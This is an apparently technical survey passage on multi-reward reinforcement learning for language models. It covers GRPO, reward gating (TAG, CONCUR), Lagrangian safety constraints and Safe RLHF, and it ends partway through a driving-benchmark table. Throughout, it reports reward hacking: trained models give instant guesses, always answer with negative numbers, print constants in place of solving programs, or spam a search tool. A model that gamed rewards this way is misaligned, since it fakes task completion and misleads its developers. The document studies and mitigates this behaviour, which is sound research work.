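Unequal reward scales cannot fully explain Qwen3's results on the maths problems. The two rewards, one for a correct answer and one for staying under 200 tokens, were both worth 0 or 1. Before training, 6.8% of the 1.7B model's answers were correct and 2.4% were under the limit. A reward as rare as brevity varies little within a group, so GRPO probably gave it less weight than correctness at first. By the end of training, practically every answer was under the limit and 12% were correct.

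Li and colleagues argue that the model favors the reward that is easiest to learn. It can earn the brevity reward on every problem with a single habit, stopping at once, whereas each correct answer takes separate work. A behavior that is easy to learn is not necessarily common at the start of training.

### Three actions and two rewards

Li and colleagues make the argument precise with a model of one prompt and a policy that chooses among three actions. One action earns nothing, the easy action always earns the auxiliary reward, and the hard action can earn the primary reward but sometimes fails. For the question about 46 to the power of 925, the easy action is the eight-token guess and the hard action is working through the problem.

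Two probabilities determine the outcomes. The *compatibility* $\eta$ is the chance that a response earns both rewards. The *primary success rate* $\rho$ is the chance that the hard action earns the primary reward in the remaining cases.

| Action | Both rewards | Auxiliary only | Primary only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Easy | $\eta$ | $1-\eta$ | 0 | 0 |
| Hard | $\eta$ | 0 | $(1-\eta)\rho$ | $(1-\eta)(1-\rho)$ |

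A rule $f(R_P, R_A)$ turns the primary score $R_P$ and the auxiliary score $R_A$ into one number. Suppose the rule treats the two alike, so that $f(1,0) = f(0,1)$, and gives more for one success than for none. The equal-weight sum does both. The easy and the hard action earn $f(1,1)$ equally often, so that part cancels. In all other cases the easy action earns $f(0,1)$ every time, while the hard action earns the same amount with probability $\rho$ and $f(0,0)$ otherwise. The easy action's lead in expected reward is therefore

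$$(1-\eta)(1-\rho)\,\bigl(f(1,0)-f(0,0)\bigr)$$

which is positive unless $\eta$ or $\rho$ equals 1. Take $\eta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.9$, so that the hard action nearly always works. Under the plain sum the easy action still averages 1.10 and the hard one 1.01. If the designer's true goal is nine parts correctness to one part brevity, the easy action is worth 0.19 and the hard one 0.83.

Li and colleagues then prove that training ends with the easy action at probability 1, for any starting policy and any step size, whenever $\eta$ and $\rho$ are both below 1. The proof uses the fact that raising a response's reward never lowers its GRPO advantage if the rest of the group stays the same. The easy action's reward is at least as high as the hard action's in every matched case, and sometimes higher, so its expected advantage is larger under any policy. Advantages within a group sum to zero, so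 the null action has a negative expected advantage and its probability goes to zero. With only the easy and hard actions left, the same constraint makes the easy action's expected advantage positive and the hard action's negative.

The easy action can take over slowly, and training can look successful at first. An action's update is proportional to its current probability, so a rare action grows slowly even with a large advantage. In a simulation that starts with the hard action at 45% and the easy one at 5%, the hard action's probability rises at first, then falls to near zero. GRPO needs about 10,000 updates to put 99% of the probability on the easy action, and with other settings it needs up to a million.

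The theorem covers GRPO, Dr.GRPO and the exact policy gradient, but not separate normalisation. It follows the average update, whereas real training follows a noisy sample. Its least realistic assumption is that $\rho$ stays fixed. A real policy gets better at maths while it trains on maths, and each improvement narrows the easy action's lead. Because the theorem assumes that the hard skill never improves, experiments have to show whether the easy habit takes over before the hard skill develops.

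If the designer cares only about the primary reward, this outcome counts as reward hacking whenever $\rho$ is above zero. If the true goal is a weighted sum with weights $w_P$ and $w_A$, it counts only when $\rho w_P > w_A$. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and a task so hard that $\rho$ is 0.05, the quick guess is the better response for the designer's goal.

### Making the easy reward conditional

If the trouble is that a response can collect the easy reward without the hard one, the natural repair is to make the easy reward conditional. Li and colleagues call their version *Trust-Anchored Gating*, or TAG. One reward component becomes the *anchor* and multiplies everything else. With $m$ other components, each with a weight $\lambda_i$ of zero or more, the combined reward is

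$$R_{\text{TAG}} = \frac{R_{\text{anchor}}\,(1 + \lambda_1 R_1 + \dots + \lambda_m R_m)}{1 + \lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_m}$$

With correctness as the anchor, brevity as the only other reward and $\lambda = 1$, a wrong answer scores 0 at any length, a long correct one scores 0.5 and a short correct one scores 1. In the earlier group of one long solution, two short guesses and a long failure, TAG gives exactly the advantages of training on correctness alone. The brevity reward starts to matter when a short correct answer appears:

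| Answer | Advantage, using the sum | Advantage, using TAG | Advantage, using correctness only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, right | 0 | 0.30 | 1 |
| Short, right | 1.41 | 1.51 | 1 |
| Short, wrong | 0 | −0.90 | −1 |
| Long, wrong | −1.41 | −0.90 | −1 |

TAG clearly separates the long solution from the short guess and still prefers the short solution to the long one.

For this reward, Li and colleagues prove the opposite. With correctness as the anchor, training ends with the hard action at probability 1 from any starting policy and for any positive $\lambda$, provided that $\rho > 0$ and $\eta < 1$. An answer that fails the anchor has the lowest reward in its group, so its advantage is never positive. The hard action's expected reward is higher by $(1-\eta)\rho/(1+\lambda)$. A larger $\lambda$ shrinks that lead but cannot reverse it, whereas the wrong weight in a weighted sum can reverse it.

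### Choosing what to gate on

TAG requires choosing one reward as the anchor. Most designers know which reward is primary, but Li and colleagues propose a test for cases where they do not. They train a copy of the model on each reward alone for 300 steps, measure how far each copy has moved from the original, and pick the reward whose copy moved least. They reason that an exploitable reward pulls the policy into strange behaviour that the original model almost never produced.

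The distance measure is the *reverse KL divergence*. For each token in text sampled from the trained copy, it takes the logarithm of the ratio of the copy's probability to the original model's, then averages over tokens. The forward version samples from the original model, so its samples rarely include behaviour that is new in the copy. In a simple example where 5% of the copy's output comes from a new behaviour far from anything the original does, the forward divergence is 0.05 and the reverse is 0.70. Moving the new behaviour further from the original's raises only the reverse divergence.

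This test picked correctness in every setting Li and colleagues tried. The copies trained on auxiliary rewards moved between 2.8 and 23 times as far per token as those trained on correctness. If the test had used the forward divergence, it would have failed on Qwen3-4B with the brevity reward, where that divergence was 0.15 for brevity and 0.68 for correctness.

But the test would choose a reward that every response already earns as the anchor, because such a reward gives zero advantages and training on it alone leaves the policy unchanged. The format reward in OmniVChat, which equals one for practically any reply, would win easily. Li and colleagues acknowledge that low drift does not guarantee agreement with the true goal. In practice, the designer's own judgement looks like the safer guide, with the test as a check on it.

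### What gating did on maths and programs

The maths experiments used difficult problems from the Big-Math collection, with 500 training steps and a limit of 512 tokens per answer. Li and colleagues tested on 1,498 held-out problems, with four answers to each. "Pass@4" is the share of problems with at least one correct answer among the four. They ran TAG with $\lambda = 1$.

| | Pass@4, 1.7B | Mean tokens, 1.7B | Pass@4, 4B | Mean tokens, 4B | Correct and short, 4B |
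|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.140 | 479 | 0.076 | 497 | 0.003 |
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 328 | 0.634 | 310 | 0.118 |
| Plain sum | 0.138 | 9 | 0.220 | 9 | 0.207 |
| TAG | 0.453 | 220 | 0.581 | 175 | 0.332 |

TAG lost 3 to 5 points of pass@4 and cut answer length by a third on the smaller model and by 44% on the larger. It also scored higher than the plain sum on the share of answers that are both correct and short, the measure most favourable to the plain sum. Even a designer who cares only about that share should therefore prefer the gate.

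The token limit makes this a harsh test. The untrained models' answers averaged 479 and 497 tokens against a limit of 512, so many of them must have been cut off before reaching an answer. Correctness-only training partly taught the models to finish in time, and correctness was about as hard to achieve at the start as it could be while still being learnable.

The gate also did less to stop bad short answers than the averages suggest. With TAG, 38.6% of the 1.7B model's answers were short and wrong, and this share stayed between 30% and 45% as $\lambda$ varied from 0.25 to 4. TAG never rewards such answers. The model probably learns to be brief on problems it can solve quickly, then answers other problems briefly too. This may do little harm, because 30% of its short answers were correct, compared with 26% of its long ones.

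A second setting used a deliberately broken auxiliary reward that gave credit whenever the final answer was a negative number. The true answer is negative on only about 5% of the problems, so almost no response can earn both rewards. Under the plain sum, the share of negative answers rose to nearly 100% on both models, and pass@4 fell to 0.026 and 0.041. With TAG, pass@4 was 0.494 and 0.632, level with correctness-only training, and negative answers were no more common than under that training. This shows that gating a worthless reward behind a sound one can make it nearly harmless.

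For programming, Li and colleagues kept only problems whose human-written solution needs at least 10 milliseconds on a large input, which left 3,741 for training and 185 for testing. They gave the auxiliary reward to programs that ran in under 60 milliseconds, which some correct programs can do. In a variant, the limit was 3 milliseconds. No correct program was that fast, so the surest way to earn the reward was to exit immediately.

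| Pass@4 | Speed reward, 1.7B | Speed reward, 4B | Instant-exit reward, 1.7B | Instant-exit reward, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.176 | 0.459 | 0.176 | 0.459 |
| Correctness only | 0.325 | 0.593 | 0.325 | 0.593 |
| Plain sum | 0.096 | 0.350 | 0.000 | 0.108 |
| TAG | 0.355 | 0.595 | 0.335 | 0.585 |

Models trained on the plain sum wrote programs that printed a constant without reading the input. The gated models sometimes found a faster method. On one problem, the model trained on correctness alone used a nested loop, while TAG's model made a single pass with running totals. But the average gains were small. Mean running time fell from 359 to 307 milliseconds on the 1.7B model and from 486 to 434 on the 4B model. On the smaller model, the share of programs that were both correct and faster than the human solution did not improve (0.099 against 0.103).

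If difficulty is the cause, the damage should shrink when the primary task is easier or when responses can readily earn both rewards. The results on larger models mostly fit. Qwen3-30B had a 4,096-token limit and got 54% of answers right before training. With the brevity reward, the share of single answers that were correct finished at 0.579 under the plain sum and 0.663 under TAG, against 0.708 when training rewarded correctness alone. The plain sum therefore reduced accuracy, but far less than it did on the small models. Llama-3.1-8B, on problems chosen to suit its level, kept an accuracy between 0.55 and 0.62 under the plain sum, and TAG did hardly better at 0.627. Correctness-only training reached 0.766, so any pressure towards brevity greatly reduced this model's accuracy. Llama-3.2-3B does not fit the pattern, because it started at 0.499, almost as high as Llama-3.1-8B, and still fell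 to bare guesses under the plain sum.

Difficulty offered much less protection with the broken negative-number reward, and Llama-3.1-8B dropped to 0.061 under the plain sum. On Qwen3-30B the plain sum matched correctness-only training for most of the run and then fell to 0.044, so good results halfway through a run are weak evidence that it will end well. Small auxiliary weights, separate normalisation, multipliers and using the minimum of the two rewards also failed in most of the settings where Li and colleagues tried them.

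### What the other reward loses

*GDPO* had reached a similar diagnosis, although its main argument concerns responses that receive identical advantages. Its maths experiments rewarded correct answers and, separately, responses under 4,000 tokens. A 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 reached the full length score within about the first 100 of 500 steps with both GRPO and separate normalisation, while correctness dipped. Correctness later recovered, more fully with separate normalisation, but under GRPO it began to decline again after about 400 steps. Separate normalisation thus helped the model recover on the harder reward, but it still learned the easier one first.

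The team then changed the length reward so that only correct answers could earn it. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter model on AIME, a hard maths competition.

| AIME, DeepSeek-R1-7B | Accuracy | Answers over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, any short answer earns the length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO, only correct short answers earn it | 53.3% | 29.2% |
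| GDPO, any short answer earns the length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO, only correct short answers earn it | 57.7% | 12.3% |

The gate lifted GDPO's accuracy by 4.6 points, from below the untrained model to above it, but overlong answers rose from one in 500 to one in eight. The gate protects the accuracy reward but weakens the length reward, because a wrong answer now gets no reward for being short. On problems that the model usually gets wrong, it therefore has little incentive to keep its answers short. The side effect should be largest on the hardest problems, and it was. On the easier MATH benchmark, where the model is right 94% of the time, the overlong share rose only from 0.1% to 1.4%, and accuracy did not change.

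How good this trade is depends on how strict the 4,000-token limit was. If it was a preference, a violation rate of 12.3% is a large improvement on the untrained model's 85.6%, and the extra accuracy is welcome. If it was a hard limit on memory or cost, the gate made violations sixty times more common.

The accuracy gain also needs some caution. The 2024 AIME has 30 problems, so 4.6 points is between one and two of them, averaged over 16 attempts each. On the other four benchmarks, the gate changed GDPO's accuracy by −0.4 to +1.9 points. GRPO with the gate has the same reward as TAG with $\lambda = 1$, apart from a factor of two that normalisation removes. It recovered 3.1 points of accuracy but still finished below the untrained model. The gate's benefit in this study is therefore much smaller than Li and colleagues report, presumably because a model that already solves half of the AIME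 problems and has 4,000 tokens to work with stands to lose far less accuracy without the gate.

An easy reward without a gate does not always win, either. In its coding experiments, *GDPO* added a reward for code that runs without crashing, which a trivial program can earn. The share of programs that crashed fell from 13.2% to 2.5% on one benchmark, while the share of tests passed fell by 0.2 to 3.3 points across four benchmarks. A program that passes every test also runs without crashing, so the two rewards never conflict on solved problems. A reward for short answers can conflict with correctness, because a correct proof or program may need to be long.

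### When every answer is correct

A gate only ranks answers that pass above answers that fail. Leng, Si and colleagues (2026), in *CONCUR*, looked at what happens once the policy solves a problem reliably. When every answer in a group is correct, the primary reward is the same for all of them, so the auxiliary reward alone decides which answers training reinforces. Normalising each reward separately makes this worse, because it gives small differences the same spread as large ones. If eight answers are all correct and one has a length score 0.01 lower than the rest, that answer scores −2.47, which is lower than the −1.87 a wrong answer scores in a group with four right and four wrong answers.

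Leng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on a mixture of maths, code, instruction following and writing, with length rewards gated on each task's primary reward. Towards the end of training, every answer had the top primary score in 16% of the maths groups. Removing the gated rewards raised the maths score by 7.9 points and lowered the writing score by 5.3. The rewards therefore hurt maths despite the gate, but removing them was not a general solution because they helped writing.

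The proposed remedy, CONCUR, adjusts the normalised auxiliary scores as little as possible under two conditions. An answer with a higher primary reward cannot get a lower auxiliary score than one with a lower primary reward, and all answers with the top primary reward get the same auxiliary score. Across three models, CONCUR scored higher on average than seven existing methods and higher than dropping the gated rewards.

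Leng and colleagues prove that on a right-or-wrong task with one gated length reward, CONCUR's advantages within a group are those of training on correctness alone, multiplied by a factor between 1 and 2. The length reward therefore no longer distinguishes short correct answers from long ones, a distinction TAG is designed to reward. CONCUR suits a designer who added the length reward to discourage rambling failures, but one who wants shorter solutions needs something closer to TAG. A variant of CONCUR relaxes the second condition when the auxiliary reward has tended to agree with the primary reward among passing answers. It never does so on a right-or-wrong task, because all passing answers get the same primary reward.

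### Gates in working recipes

Developers used gates before anyone proved theorems about them, and not all gates depend on the same condition. One recent case closely resembles the brevity experiments. *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026) trained models with one reward for correct answers and another for answers in the target language. The first phase added the two rewards together, and between 44% and 82% of all the reward went to incorrect answers. The models' language scores rose to nearly 100% while their accuracy stayed low. The second phase gave the language reward only to correct answers.

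*StructReward* (2026), a recipe for reasoning about images, gates on the final answer in the same way:

$$R = 0.10\,R_{\text{fmt}} + 0.25\,R_{\text{right}} + 0.75\,R_{\text{right}} R_{\text{rule}}\,(1 + 0.15\,R_{\text{cons}})$$

Here $R_{\text{fmt}}$ rewards format, $R_{\text{right}}$ a correct final answer, $R_{\text{rule}}$ reasoning steps that match a reference, and $R_{\text{cons}}$ agreement between the last step and the stated answer. A wrong answer earns at most 0.10, while a correct one earns between 0.25 and 1.21, with most of that range depending on the reasoning steps. Once the model is reliably right, the auxiliary rewards supply nearly all the training signal, as in CONCUR's all-correct groups, but here that is by design.

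*CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) instead uses format and language as the gate. It multiplies the whole score, including correctness, by 0 unless the answer starts with a single non-empty reasoning block, and by a factor between 0 and 1 for language and script. The developers also had to reject blocks that contained only placeholders such as "none" or "no reasoning", because a model had produced them earlier. Before the gate is applied, correctness and a group of style measures each make up half the score, so the gate doesn't stop a wrong answer in good form from earning half marks.

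The direction of the gate matters most for safety. TAG gives $1/(1+\lambda)$ to a response that solves the task but breaks a rule, and 0 to any response that fails the task, whether or not it keeps the rule. Correctness is therefore the wrong anchor when the rule matters more than the task.

Some developers therefore keep safety as a separate score. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its chat models, explains that helpfulness and safety sometimes trade off, which makes it hard for a single reward model to judge both well, so Meta trained a separate model for each. A developer can then make one score conditional on the other, which is impossible once a single model has blended them.

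OpenAI multiplied the two. In the reward that Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe, and which OpenAI used in training GPT-5, a response earns

$$r = h \cdot s$$

where $h$ is helpfulness and $s$ is compliance with the safety policy, both between 0 and 1. A severe violation has $s = 0$ and earns nothing however helpful it is. The product works as a gate in both directions, because a safe but useless reply also earns nothing. That could have left the model with no way to earn a reward on a dangerous request. Yuan and colleagues avoid this by counting "indirect" helpfulness, such as a clear refusal that offers a safe alternative, so a response with a high score exists for nearly every prompt.

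For less serious violations, the product lets a model trade safety for helpfulness. A fully helpful reply with a safety score of 0.5 earns the same reward as a fully safe reply with a helpfulness score of 0.5. In a comparison of two models that differed only in their safety training, the new method improved safety on prompts with both legitimate and harmful uses and kept it similar on harmless and malicious ones. However, the other model was trained to refuse, so the comparison does not show whether multiplying $h$ and $s$ works better than adding them.

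Verma describes the move from a sum to a gate in more detail. The reward that rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell was for a web-search agent. Verma trained it on four behavioural scores and one correctness score, F1, which measures word overlap with the right answer. The behavioural scores rewarded using retrieved passages and penalised too many searches, repeated queries and malformed tool calls. Between steps 500 and 1,000 the reward climbed to about 0.50 while exact-match accuracy on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Verma first suspected that long answers were running into the length limit and doubled it, but the run failed again.

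The fix was to multiply the four behavioural terms by a gate, $F_1 \cdot \sigma(F_1)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The gate is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 for an F1 of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect match. Verma reports that the hacking stopped. In a later comparison, the run without the gate did not fail but performed worse. A run with F1 alone failed after about 600 steps, with the agent making far more searches than it needed.

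Verma recommends a smooth gate over an on-off one, partly to keep the reward differentiable. The training algorithm doesn't need a differentiable reward, because it only multiplies the reward by the gradient of the response's log-probability. The smooth gate does give partial credit for near misses, which can matter a great deal. But three of the four gated terms are penalties, so an agent that gives a completely wrong answer is not penalized for spamming the search tool. Verma acknowledges that the book's several sets of results for this agent do not all agree, and that the runs that removed single behavioural terms never finished.

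### When the gate stays shut

TAG assumes that one reward should take priority over the others. Li and colleagues list this as a limitation and leave open what to do when there are several primary rewards or none. An assistant that must be both correct and harmless has two primary rewards, but the formula allows only one anchor.

The more practical problem is that a gate can stay shut. The theorem for TAG needs $\rho > 0$. If the policy never satisfies the anchor, every response scores 0, so every advantage is 0 and the policy does not change. With finite groups, the signal is weak even when the policy occasionally satisfies the anchor. A policy that solves a problem 1% of the time produces no correct answer in 92% of groups of eight, and with the gate those groups give no signal. The plain sum does give a signal in those groups, but it pushes the policy towards guessing.

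Li and colleagues ran one experiment close to this limit. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on the same hard problems as the Qwen models, and it started at about 6% accuracy. Correctness-only training raised accuracy to 20.1%, TAG to 17.9% and the plain sum to 17.2%, even though the sum had shortened the answers to about eight tokens. When the model hardly learns the primary skill under any method, the gate has little to protect, and the low accuracy makes the damage done by the sum hard to see.

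Verma calls this the cold-start problem and treats it as separate from reward hacking. The gate worked for the search agent because F1 gives partial credit, so the gate was at least slightly open for many answers. If a gate would be closed for nearly all answers, Verma advises training on example answers first, adding partial credit, or starting with easier problems, and only then gating. An ablation in *A Better Spur Should Start From Each Objective* (2026) shows how much partial credit can matter, though it concerns very sparse rewards rather than gates. A model trained with GRPO reached 62.5% accuracy on a set of 1,000 products with a smoothed reward and 4.1% without smoothing.

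## The view that a strict constraint needs a threshold

A gate applies to one response at a time and gives no training signal when no response passes. Safe reinforcement learning instead sets a target violation rate for the policy as a whole, and training raises or lowers the penalty for breaking a rule until the policy stays within that rate.

### Finding the penalty instead of choosing it

With $J_R(\pi)$ for the policy's expected reward, $J_C(\pi)$ for its violation rate and $d$ for the permitted rate, the problem is

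$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

Maximizing a weighted sum of rewards can fail to produce the policy the designer wants, whatever the weight. Suppose the policy can break a rule and earn 1 or keep it and earn 0, and the designer permits a violation rate of up to 30%. If the policy breaks the rule with probability $p$ and each violation incurs a penalty of $w$, the expected total is $p(1-w)$. The best policy always breaks the rule when $w$ is below 1 and never breaks it when $w$ is above 1. When $w$ is exactly 1, every $p$ gives the same total, so no weight singles out $p = 0.3$, which earns the most within the designer's limit.

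If the limit is zero, though, any penalty weight above 1 works in this example. So the case for a threshold is strongest when the designer tolerates some violations. For a strict constraint, the remaining argument for a threshold is that nobody knows beforehand how large the penalty weight must be.

The standard way to solve the constrained problem is to fold the limit into one expression, the *Lagrangian*, with a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$:

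$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_C(\pi) - d)$$

The policy's updates try to raise $L$ and the multiplier's updates try to lower it. While the violation rate is above $d$, a larger $\lambda$ lowers $L$, so the penalty grows. Once the rate is below $d$, a smaller $\lambda$ lowers $L$, so the penalty shrinks, if necessary to zero. After each batch the update is

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda + \alpha\,(J_C - d)\bigr)$$

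where $\alpha$ is a step size. Take a limit of 1%, a step size of 20 and a starting multiplier of 1.

1. In the first batch, 6% of responses break the rule. The excess is 0.05, so $\lambda$ rises to 2.
2. The heavier penalty brings violations down to 3%, and $\lambda$ rises to 2.4.
3. Violations reach 1%, exactly the limit, and $\lambda$ stays at 2.4.
4. The next batch contains no violations. $\lambda$ falls to 2.2, and the policy has a little more room to pursue the reward.

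A batch with no violations lowers this multiplier by at most 0.2, while a batch full of violations would raise it by 19.8. If the limit were zero, the multiplier could never fall, so every reported violation would raise it permanently, including those that a faulty checker reports by mistake.

### Rewards that mislead past a certain point

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) were the first to use multipliers on several language-model rewards, in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. Their aim was to stop increasing each reward before it became misleading, which had little to do with safety. They trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to supply the next line of an everyday conversation. One reward, METEOR, measured overlap with a reference reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent as the reference, such as asking or informing.

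Moskovitz and colleagues trained on one reward at a time and tracked a separate evaluation score, built from six other measures of text quality and variety. As the training reward increased, the evaluation score rose and then fell. They call the turning point the *proxy point*, and they later used proxy points of 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent. Increasing a reward past its proxy point meets the usual definition of reward hacking.

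The proxy points also depend on each other. The team fitted a surface to the evaluation score as a function of both rewards, and its peak was not at the proxy points they had found for each reward separately. Thresholds taken from this surface worked better in training. A safe limit measured for one reward alone may therefore be wrong once a second, correlated reward is added.

The team then used these thresholds in several constrained objectives. The two that did best kept the policy as close as possible to the original model while requiring each reward either to reach at least its proxy point or to equal it. The equality version allows negative multipliers, which push a reward back down after it overshoots. Both beat PPO on a weighted sum of the rewards, even though the team chose PPO's weights from ten trial runs, the same number it used to find the proxy points. The equality version also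 held up better than PPO when training ran three times as long.

The accuracy of the thresholds mattered. When they were 10% too low, the evaluation score rose quickly and then levelled off too early. When they were 10% too high, the policy pushed the rewards past the point where they were useful. Finding the right values requires measuring the true goal at least occasionally. Moskovitz and colleagues made this easier with a search that adjusts the thresholds during a single run, but it still needs those measurements. They chose their evaluation score because both rewards eventually stop tracking it, and they say that it does not model human preferences. The experiment shows how over-optimisation works with two rewards, but it gives little evidence of how often it happens or how bad it gets in large models.

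A later paper, *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), applies the method to a single learned reward model. It repeats the measurement several times and keeps the most cautious proxy point.

### A separate model for harm

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, used a threshold to limit harmful responses. Annotators ranked pairs of responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and labelled a response safe only if it carried no risk in any of 14 categories. They agreed more often on helpfulness (69.0%) and harmlessness (66.5%) than on a single overall preference (61.7%). The team used these judgements to train a reward model for helpfulness and a *cost model* for harm. The cost model's loss pushes the scores of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless ones below it.

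Dai and colleagues write $C(x,y)$ for the cost model's score and first apply the constraint to every response, $C(x,y) \le 0$. They find that form too hard to enforce with reinforcement learning and replace it with an average, under which very safe responses can offset a harmful one:

$$\mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d \le 0$$

They update the multiplier on a logarithmic scale, using a moving average of the left-hand side, $J_C$:

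$$\ln \lambda \leftarrow \ln \lambda + \alpha\,\lambda\,J_C$$

This keeps $\lambda$ positive and makes it change faster when it is larger. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and an average cost 2 above the limit, a multiplier of 1 grows by 2% in one update and a multiplier of 10 by 22%. Dividing the policy's loss by $1+\lambda$ keeps the policy's updates from growing with $\lambda$.

The team ran three rounds on Alpaca-7B, a small open model. The average cost had to be at most 0 in the first round and at most −3 in the other two, which leaves a safety margin. Before the second and third rounds, they wrote new prompts to provoke harmful answers. By the end, human raters flagged 2.45% of responses as harmful, compared with 53.08% for the original model, and found the answers more helpful. These improvements can't all be attributed to the multiplier, because every round also used new data and newly trained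 reward and cost models.

A more direct test compares the multiplier with a fixed weight on the cost. Dai and colleagues tried seven weights between 0.01 and 100. At 0.5 and below, or 5 and above, one goal improved at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but GPT-4 still judged the results worse than those of Safe RLHF. The weights were widely spaced, with none between 2 and 5, so a finer search might have narrowed the gap. Moskovitz and colleagues point out, however, that fixing the multipliers from the start would not guarantee the right policy even if someone knew their ideal values. In the two-action example, every policy scores the same at the ideal weight of 1, so that weight does not favor the right one.

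The follow-ups to Safe RLHF mostly changed the form of the guarantee or the place where the trade-off happens:

- *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) objects that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to satisfy the constraint. It replaces the average with a requirement that must hold with high probability.
- *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) carries the same logarithmic update over to models that take images as well as text.
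- *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model frozen and makes the trade-off while the model generates text.

### Constraints without a multiplier

In *The Perfect Blend*, Xu, Helenowski and colleagues at Meta (2024) keep the constraints but drop the multiplier. They argue that one set of reward weights cannot suit every prompt, because a mix of 90% helpfulness and 10% harmlessness may be fine for an innocent question but risky for a dangerous one. They sort prompts by task and give each task its own reward model, training settings and set of *judges*. The judges, which are simple programs or language models, flag responses that break a constraint or show signs of reward hacking.

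Training makes responses more likely if they pass every judge and score well, and less likely if they violate a constraint and score poorly. Xu and colleagues avoid the multiplier update because they consider it hard to manage at the scale of large language models. Their judges evaluate individual responses, so the method is closer to a gate than to a permitted violation rate.

They tested it on a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. PPO's scores on two programming benchmarks dropped sharply partway through training, which the team attributes to reward hacking, while the scores of models trained with judges kept improving. They report gains over PPO of 5% on the programming benchmark HumanEval and 12.5% on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user questions. The recipe changes the judges, the separation of tasks and the optimiser together, so we can't tell from these gains how much the constraints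 contributed.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) also replaces the moving multiplier with a fixed penalty. By the argument from the two-action example, a fixed penalty is better suited to a strict constraint than to a tolerated violation rate.

### Why GRPO distorts the multipliers

Safe RLHF and the work on proxy points both used PPO. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) shows how GRPO's normalisation within each group interferes with multipliers.

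They give each rule $k$ a cost $C_k$ that is 1 when a response breaks the rule and 0 otherwise, so a limit of 0.01 means a violation rate of 1%. (Safe RLHF's cost was a continuous score, and its threshold of −3 has no such reading.) The multipliers and the weight on the reward, $\lambda_R$, always add up to one. The combined score is

$$S = \lambda_R R - \sum_k \lambda_k C_k$$

The obvious next step is to treat $S$ as an ordinary reward and apply GRPO. Writing $Z$ for a component's standardised score within the group and $\sigma$ for a standard deviation, the advantage becomes

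$$A = \frac{\lambda_R\,\sigma_R}{\sigma_S}\,Z_R - \sum_k \frac{\lambda_k\,\sigma_k}{\sigma_S}\,Z_k$$

The spread $\sigma_k$ acts as a hidden weight, as in any plain sum. With multipliers, the effective weight on a rule is $\lambda_k \sigma_k / \sigma_S$, where $\sigma_S$ is the spread of the combined score and depends on every multiplier. In the example below, the reward and two rules are uncorrelated, and for simplicity the weights need not add up to one.

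| | Reward | Rule 1 | Rule 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread within the group | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Weights at first | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Effective weights | 0.94 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Weights after rule 1's multiplier rises | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Effective weights | 0.37 | 0.93 | 0.06 |

The multiplier for rule 2 stayed the same, but its effect in this group dropped by 60%. Girgis and colleagues prove that, in general, changing one multiplier affects the update both through that rule's own penalty and through an extra term that depends on the covariance between the rule's cost and the combined score.

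The table also shows that the problem is limited within the group, because the denominator shrinks the reward and rule 2 by the same factor and so preserves the balance between them. The serious damage happens between groups. Suppose the policy breaks a rule too often, and the multiplier update has lowered the reward's weight to 0.01 to make the policy focus on the rule. If all the responses in a group keep the rule, or all break it, the cost cancels out and $S$ varies only through $0.01R$. Dividing by the standard deviation then removes the 0.01, and the reward acts at full strength. The multiplier can hold the reward back only in groups whose responses differ on the rule.

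The remedy is to normalise first and weight afterwards:

$$A = \lambda_R Z_R - \sum_k \lambda_k Z_k$$

A reward weight of 0.01 is now effectively 0.01 in every group. The formula is MO-GRPO's, with multipliers in place of fixed weights. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that it no longer exactly optimises the original Lagrangian, because each group rescales the reward and the costs. The rescaling does less harm here than with fixed weights, because the multiplier keeps adjusting until the measured violation rate reaches the limit, whatever the units. But the multiplier can't help in groups without a violation, where the rule still contributes nothing to the update.

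In a small simulation, an agent had to cross a grid to a goal while avoiding lava and keeping its battery charged, with a limit of 1% on each kind of violation. When the team summed the scores before normalising, both violation rates fell almost to zero early in training and stayed there, even though the multipliers were small. The formula also accounts for this, since a rule has an effective weight of 1, however small its multiplier, when its score is the only one that varies in a group. With separate normalisation, the violation rates rose to the limit, training was steadier across five seeds and the final policy was better at reaching the goal. This counts against summing first only if the 1% was an allowance for the agent to use. A designer who wanted no contact with lava at all might have preferred the summed version.

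### Driving

Girgis and colleagues then trained a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model to plan a car's path, using the NAVSIM-v2 benchmark. The benchmark's overall score multiplies several pass-or-fail checks, including staying on the drivable area and causing no collision, by an average of softer measures such as progress and comfort. The team used that average as the reward and put constraints on collisions, drivable area and driving direction, each with a target of 99% compliance. The table gives results on the benchmark's first stage, which consists of real, difficult scenes.

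| Stage 1 | On drivable area | No at-fault collision | Progress | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.789 | 0.953 | 0.836 | 0.651 |
| Equal weights, summed first | 0.625 | 0.891 | 0.968 | 0.445 |
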